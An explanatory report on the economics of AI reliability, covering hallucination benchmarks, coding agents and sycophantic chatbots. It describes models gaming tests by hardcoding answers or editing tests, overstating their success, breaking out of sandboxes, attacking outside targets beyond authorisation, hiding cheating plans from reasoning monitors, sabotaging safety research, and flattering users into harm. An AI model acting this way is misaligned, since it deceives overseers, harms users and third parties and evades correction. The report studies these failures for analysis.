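Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests models on 3,000 questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory. They gain a point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer and score zero for declining to answer, with net scores running from −100 to 100. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 50% confidence, which is a lenient threshold for medicine or law.

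Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 46. (These results predate Claude Fable 5.2.) Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly (68 − 46). The shares for Gemini 4 Carbon can be calculated from its net score and its published hallucination rate of 11%, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't right.

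| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong (%) | about 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right (%) | about 37 | 10 |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | about 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is better for buyers whose loss from a wrong answer is less than about half the value of a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for buyers who lose more. The 3-point row is a rough guide, because a model told about the higher penalty might decline to answer more often.

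These error rates are much higher than most users would see, because the questions are hard and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that models had largely mastered. Many products also let a model search the web. Searching doesn't remove the incentive to guess, though, since a model that finds nothing useful still has to either guess or decline to answer.

### Why the tests are slow to change

In the experiment with paired answers, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both started at 49% accuracy. If OpenAI alone had adopted the fix, GPT-5 would have dropped to 42%, behind Grok 4, despite making less than a third as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5 would instead have led by 28 to 2. Whether OpenAI gains from the fix therefore depends on how the popular leaderboards score errors, which OpenAI doesn't control.

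A developer can publish its own penalised score, but buyers can't compare models unless rivals publish the same figure. Buyers also have reason to distrust a test that a seller picked. If the developer persuaded everyone to switch, any rival with a cautious model would benefit just as much. So each developer has a fairly weak reason to put money or reputation into changing the tests, even if most would prefer better tests.

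Kalai and colleagues may overstate how much the tests matter. They write that developers effectively optimise their models for test scores, but they don't measure this, and they acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, including paying customers.

Since 2025, some test-makers have changed their scoring to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index that buyers use to compare models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped three tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. This gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3 of the 15 available points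 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so on this test the index favours the more cautious model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of commercial products that answer questions from a company's documents, goes further by subtracting 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so it measures how they normally behave.

Most common tests haven't followed. Several other tests in the index are still pass or fail, including its version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests in the 2025 review. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining. It adds that developers sometimes train models on benchmark questions, in which case the scoring rule directly trains the model to guess. Tests of agents have a similar flaw. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent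 missing a necessary detail usually scores at least as well by guessing as by stopping to ask, because asking uses up its limited turns. An early wrong guess can then spoil the rest of a long task.

Changing the scoring may not be enough either. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess only when the test rewards guessing. With the penalty stated, their fix no longer hurt accuracy. When told always to answer, GPT-5 went from 50% to 51%, because it could use its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. But without the fix, all four models scored below zero when the instructions set the penalty at 3 or 9 points. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

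Smaller models barely react to the penalty and respond much more to the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

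Moon also tried making the decision outside the model. Moon asked the model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting estimate using questions with known answers, and withheld answers that fell below the threshold. This beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but did worse than the line at 75% when the adjustment was set up on one set of questions and applied to another. A company using this method would probably need to recalibrate it for its own kind of question, which adds to the cost.

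### Whether better models will solve the problem anyway

If models learn more, they will have fewer gaps to fill with guesses, and developers already have strong commercial reasons to build models that know more. Dedicated work on hallucination would then be a poor use of money. The letter-counting example supports this view, because a model with better reasoning stopped making the mistake without special training in honesty.

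The trend since late 2025 also supports it. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading net score rose from 33 in spring 2026 to 54 in October, even though the questions were harder by then. The most accurate models also make fewer errors than before. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in spring, at 57% according to Artificial Analysis, and its net score of 20 implies that it got 37% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 22% wrong in October.

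But more accurate models don't seem to guess less when they lack the right answer. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figure was about 69% for Fable 5.1, compared with 11% for the less accurate Gemini 4 Carbon. The difference between being accurate and guessing less is even clearer in Google's earlier models. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 55% and Gemini 3 Pro's at 56%, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher net score, which means it guessed wrongly less often. From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by only about 4 points, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 22% to about 5%. That comparison is inexact because the questions changed, but it is hard to explain such a large drop by greater accuracy alone.

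OpenAI argues more generally against waiting for better models, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. It adds that a weak model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a strong one. For example, a model with no Māori can state that it can't answer a question in the language, but a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

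As models become more capable, they will probably continue to invent fewer facts, but getting them to admit ignorance seems to take separate work. Google has apparently done some of that work, though the scores don't show its methods or what they cost. Its effort suggests that it expected customers to value the result, or that it wanted to lead a ranking that had begun to penalise errors.

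## Coding agents that fake results or fail on long tasks

When a chatbot invents a fact, the user decides what to do with it, but a coding agent builds on its own mistakes. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and see the results. If a user asks for a shipping calculator, the agent reads the existing code, writes a change, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again until it considers the job finished or runs out of time.

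Tests are short programs that check the code on particular examples. Suppose a test checks that a 2 kg parcel costs $8 to send. The agent can write a proper formula or a line that returns $8 whenever the weight is 2 kg. Both versions pass, and the user may not notice the second until someone tries to send a 3 kg parcel. The second is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing the task. Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, often with passing tests as the reward, so training reinforces a trick that passes the tests just as it does a real solution.

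### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic disclosed this behaviour in its system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The model occasionally returned the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its code. It usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed, for instance because the tests contradicted each other. It often left a comment marking the special case, so a customer who read the code carefully could find it.

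User testing had missed the problem because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic found it during safety monitoring, using automated classifiers to scan training transcripts. A developer deciding how much to spend on such monitoring could easily overlook that it can also catch product defects.

Anthropic greatly reduced the behaviour before launch but didn't eliminate it. It advised customers to ask explicitly for general solutions, and to watch for unexpected changes to test files and for long cycles of editing and retesting the same file. Customers who followed this advice took on some of the work of dealing with the defect.

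### Whether later models cheat less

Developers measure reward hacking by giving a model tasks it can't complete honestly and counting how often it fakes a result. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The figures are the percentage of impossible tasks on which each model cheated.

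| Task and instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Operating a computer, no instruction about hacking | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Operating a computer, told not to hack | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview cheated less in every row, but its larger improvement was in obeying the instruction not to cheat. Earlier models had mostly ignored such requests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from 2025 in which a model hacked 80% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told not to. Asking it to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%. Customers gain a lot from a model that responds to the instruction, because adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort.

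Anthropic's newest figures measure how often its models break out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. These rates count breakouts rather than faked tests, so they don't continue the series in the table, but they show the same trend.

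One reason for caution is that the 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, it may behave worse with customers. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Progress has also been uneven across the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and METR didn't consider either figure robust.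 Rogero's review shows that studies comparing several models have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more, so developers can't assume the problem will either disappear or grow by itself.

### Why the same fault worries safety researchers

Customers see reward hacking as bad workmanship, while safety researchers see a system that pursues its score against the wishes of the people in charge of it and sometimes hides what it has done. They worry that such a system will do more damage as it becomes more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on their tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, none of whom had asked for the models' work. Rogero recounts that the models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months before a crash exposed them. OpenAI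 fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate.

A second worry is that a model that learns to cheat on code may also learn to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early with an exit code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on.

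The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with fictional attackers and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have missed the problem.

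The most surprising result came from a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the researchers changed the model's training instructions to present hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. One interpretation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns that it is the kind of system that defies people, and that giving it permission to cheat prevents this second lesson. Nobody understands the mechanism well. Rogero adds that later work found gaps in the technique and that its inventors recommend it as one layer of protection among several.

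The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but its rates don't apply to commercial products. Anthropic taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where they worked, so it cheated far more than a released model would. The study is still strong evidence that a fix can remove the danger without making the product more reliable, because a customer using the inoculated model would have received the same fake code as before.

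The two jobs sometimes coincide. In the same study, preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so closing a loophole in the training tests does both. But developers can rarely close every loophole, and some attempts to do so can satisfy the customer while leaving the danger in place. For example, a developer can have a second model read an agent's written reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. Rogero reports that this can teach the agent to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still cheat. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training, and warned that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection.

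### Why reliability is worth more on long tasks

An honest agent can also fail by making an ordinary mistake somewhere in a long job. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 1 step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 37% |

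Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a customer and a failed one costs $40 to clean up. On a one-step task, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the average value of a run from $93 to about $99. On a 20-step task, the same improvement raises it from about $10 to about $75. The customer would gain more than ten times as much on the longer task, and the developer could charge for some of that gain.

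The formula leaves out recovery. An agent that runs its tests can notice a mistake and repair it, and if it fixes four out of five of its errors, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are scattered at random, but in practice they tend to cluster in particular tasks. If an agent fails every step of one task in twenty and does the rest perfectly, its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of its tasks rather than 36%.

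Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with only some of its failures. The 20-step figures illustrate how quickly small errors can add up, but they probably exaggerate the problem for an agent that checks its work.

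### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

METR's main measure, the time horizon, can be used to compare the two. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the humans took. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file.

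| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

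Both horizons more than tripled between the first row and the last. The estimates are very uncertain (the last 80% horizon could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7 hours), but METR finds that the two trends are very similar over the longer run. On this measure reliability has kept pace, in that agents have become more likely to complete a task of any given length. But there is still a gap between the tasks an agent can do and those it can do dependably, so customers who give each new model harder work will continue to see many failures.

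An 80% success rate is also low for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough extrapolation from the curve behind Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons, 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours, puts its 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes. The true figure could be very different, because the curve is unreliable so far from the data.

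These were still the latest horizons METR had published as of early October 2026. Few of its tasks are long enough to challenge newer models, and cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. Cheating also affects the older figures. Metavert notes that in a METR review from the spring, at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Capability has clearly kept rising. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

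A model's 80% horizon grows whenever the model gets better at the tasks, whereas Rabanser and colleagues used measures, such as consistency between runs, that are meant to set accuracy aside. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Both findings can be true, because agents now succeed at more tasks but are still erratic on the tasks they can sometimes do.

Their breakdown helps show where dedicated work might be worth doing instead of other work. Recent models committed fewer violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for these qualities. Consistency between runs improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A developer can probably get much of the higher success rate it wants from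 general capability work it would do anyway, but it can't expect that work to make its models consistent too.

These results come from customer service and general assistant tasks rather than coding, and the customer service test had only 26 usable tasks. Reliability improved moderately on the structured customer service tasks but hardly at all on the open-ended assistant tasks. It may have improved more for coding agents, whose work is easier to test.

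How much a customer will pay for reliability depends on whether anyone reviews the work. Coding assistants became popular while still fairly unreliable because programmers checked their output before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be good to use with that kind of review but terrible to leave unattended. As companies remove people from the process to save on wages, the same error rate costs them more.

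### Why teams of agents check less

Companies increasingly split long jobs among several agents, which adds another way to fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

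The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't achieve both, so the task showed which goal they put first. Catching 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within the budget means treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases.

The teams gave much more weight to the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, which required balancing a news recommender's page views against the misinformation it promoted, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17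 for the other models. A buyer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents with one module each were less likely to run the whole program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

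That analysis is suggestive but not conclusive. An AI model labelled the behaviours after being told how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. All the models came from Anthropic.

The remedies that managers might try first didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's code failed to close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, worked considerably better. The most dependable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In the sepsis task, it brought every model's team back to roughly the level of a single agent. In the news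 task, teams came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

The safety lead was one of the eight existing coders, so a company could try this without adding an agent. It might still hesitate, because the goals were designed to conflict, so a better safety score meant a worse business score. The change could pay for itself at a hospital, which would probably accept higher treatment costs to avoid deaths and lawsuits. It could lose money for the owner of a news site, who would lose page views while much of the benefit from less misinformation would go to society at large.

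### Which fixes a buyer would pay for

Customers are most likely to pay for an agent that reports honestly on its own work. A programmer who believes a false claim of success may waste hours looking for the fault in the wrong place. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's reading of Anthropic's June 2026 card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time in a test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions, looking for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

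Agents that stay within bounds also seem easier to sell. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and told customers they could delegate work to it with greater confidence. It supported this with a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. An advertisement doesn't prove that customers pay more, but OpenAI evidently expected them to care. The fix also protects outsiders, since the next victim of such an attack might not be a customer.

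However, buyers can pay only for differences they can see, and benchmark scores may not show this one. Rogero reports that when the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a popular coding benchmark, the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A developer that stopped its agent from doing this could fall in the rankings, much as a developer that discourages guessing can. Large customers can avoid the problem by testing agents on their own private code, but smaller ones will often rely on the published scores.

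No customer would notice inoculation prompting, because it doesn't improve the code a model writes. Developers may still use it to protect their own research from sabotage, since changing a line in the training instructions costs almost nothing. It is harder to see who would pay for expensive work that customers also wouldn't notice, such as checking whether a model that has stopped cheating in tests has only become better at hiding it.

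## Flattering chatbots: when users prefer the harmful version

Customers can't reward a safety improvement they never notice. Sycophancy is a harder problem, because customers notice it and many like it. A sycophantic model flatters its user, or agrees with them, when it shouldn't. If someone describes a hopeless business plan, a chatbot that calls it brilliant is less reliable than one that points out the flaws, and it may do harm if the person then quits their job. But the flattering chatbot is also more pleasant to talk to, so a developer that removes the flattery may improve its product and lose users as a result.

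### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By April 2025, OpenAI treated the number of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success. Engineers made many versions of an update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily.

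The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it praised users excessively and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its pre-release checks, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI released HH on 25 April because users in the A/B test had liked it.

Other users immediately complained. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

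According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each answer during reinforcement learning on several qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This score is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

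Training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one, as an example with invented numbers shows. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the main measure and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o updates on a larger source of feedback, millions of users' choices between pairs of slightly different ChatGPT answers, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. Early versions trained heavily on such choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to notes by ziyunli on an earlier Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. The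 effect on daily use was much larger, and a person who worked on the model, quoted by Low (2025), called it a "wow" bump. So users' preferences predicted growth well, but they were a poor measure of whether the model had become more capable.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had rejected HH within days because its flattery was absurd, but the milder version again became the default for hundreds of millions of people, so market pressure seems to have removed only the flattery that was easy to spot.

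Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. These reports can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

### From Code Orange to retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

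That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by year's end. Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and users could now choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

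The memo is good evidence that managers thought the safer model was slowing growth, but much weaker evidence that reducing sycophancy was the cause, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and rivals were improving too.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The company had used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, but the remaining users protested. One, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

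Fortune estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number would be several times higher with several hundred million users, which is closer to what Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small share, though these users were probably very loyal.

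### What flattery does to its users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the harm and the appeal of flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first gave 11 leading models 11,587 questions and statements and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 49% more often (48% in the body of the paper). The paper presents the increase as a difference from the human rate, so the figure is probably in percentage points, which would put the models at nearly 90%.

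Two tougher sets of examples tested whether the models would approve of bad behaviour. One had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers had decided that all of these posters were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The other set had 6,560 statements describing lying, forgery and other harmful acts. When the models clearly took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The median model took a side in only about 1,430 answers, so it may have endorsed only around a tenth of the full set.

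Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the second, the researchers also labeled the reply as coming from either a person or an AI. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a disapproving model. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

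The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the first and third experiments.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
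| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, flattery raised their belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. It also raised their trust by 6 to 9% and their willingness to return by 13%. These percentages are changes in average ratings, not in the number of people who would return. The harmful effects were at most half as large as in the imagined conflicts, while the commercially useful ones shrank much less.

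Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A good adviser would disapprove only when the user was wrong, so it would probably lose less goodwill than the disapproving model did. Some people in the third experiment may have been right about their conflict. If so, their reluctance to apologise did no harm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on willingness to make amends were larger there.

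### Why honesty is hard to sell

Reliability helps sell a product only if buyers can recognise it and want it. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study couldn't recognise it, and often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest when it had merely repeated their own view.

Even people who try several chatbots may not want the more honest one. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, when chance would have given it a third. People who chose it were especially likely to report that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that it had given the most useful advice.

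Users can have good reason to prefer a flattering answer, such as wanting sympathy after a bad day. The problems begin when they treat the sympathy as advice and, for example, refuse to apologise or abandon a treatment. The harm usually comes later, so a rating collected seconds after the answer can't reflect it, and a user who has lost a friend may never connect the loss with the chatbot.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not much when they stay satisfied, as someone with a growing delusion might.

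Flattery also harms people who never used the chatbot, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. Preventing this harm is part of E, the benefit to outsiders from a less flattering model. The user's own unnoticed loss is in neither E nor the developer's private return, G. If removing flattery drives users away, G is negative and the project loses money even if the research costs nothing, though it could still be well worth doing for society.

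Nearly half of the participants in the three-way choice preferred a neutral or challenging AI, so a developer could sell them a more honest chatbot. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But a chatbot that appeals mainly to people who already want criticism does little to protect the people most at risk from flattery.

Businesses should be more willing than individuals to buy honest chatbots, because the business usually bears the consequences when a chatbot flatters an employee or customer. An engineer may like an assistant that approves every design, but the employer pays for the recall. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service has even less reason to want it to agree with every customer who demands a refund. Businesses can also check an assistant's advice against results, at least for decisions they make often. This argument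 rests on incentives, since both sets of experiments tested individuals on personal matters. It would fail in a company that chose its software by asking staff which assistant they liked best.

### Lawsuits and lost trust

A flattering chatbot may make a company money this year but lose it more later. OpenAI had warned in its own rules for its models that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune noted when HH failed. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery increased trust after a single conversation, but trust could still collapse, either over months as bad advice accumulates or suddenly after a scandal.

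OpenAI also earns less from users' intense attachment than its usage figures might suggest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long trial with 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays no more for chatting eight hours a day, and the developer pays for the computing power used each hour. Unless a developer sells advertising, it gains from flattery mainly by attracting new subscribers and keeping those who would otherwise cancel.

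Lawsuits are a more direct cost. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the same proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict or settlement by early December.

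One suit filed in October concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February, about two days after her last dose of seizure medication. Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o planned the withdrawal and encouraged their daughter to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In an earlier case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

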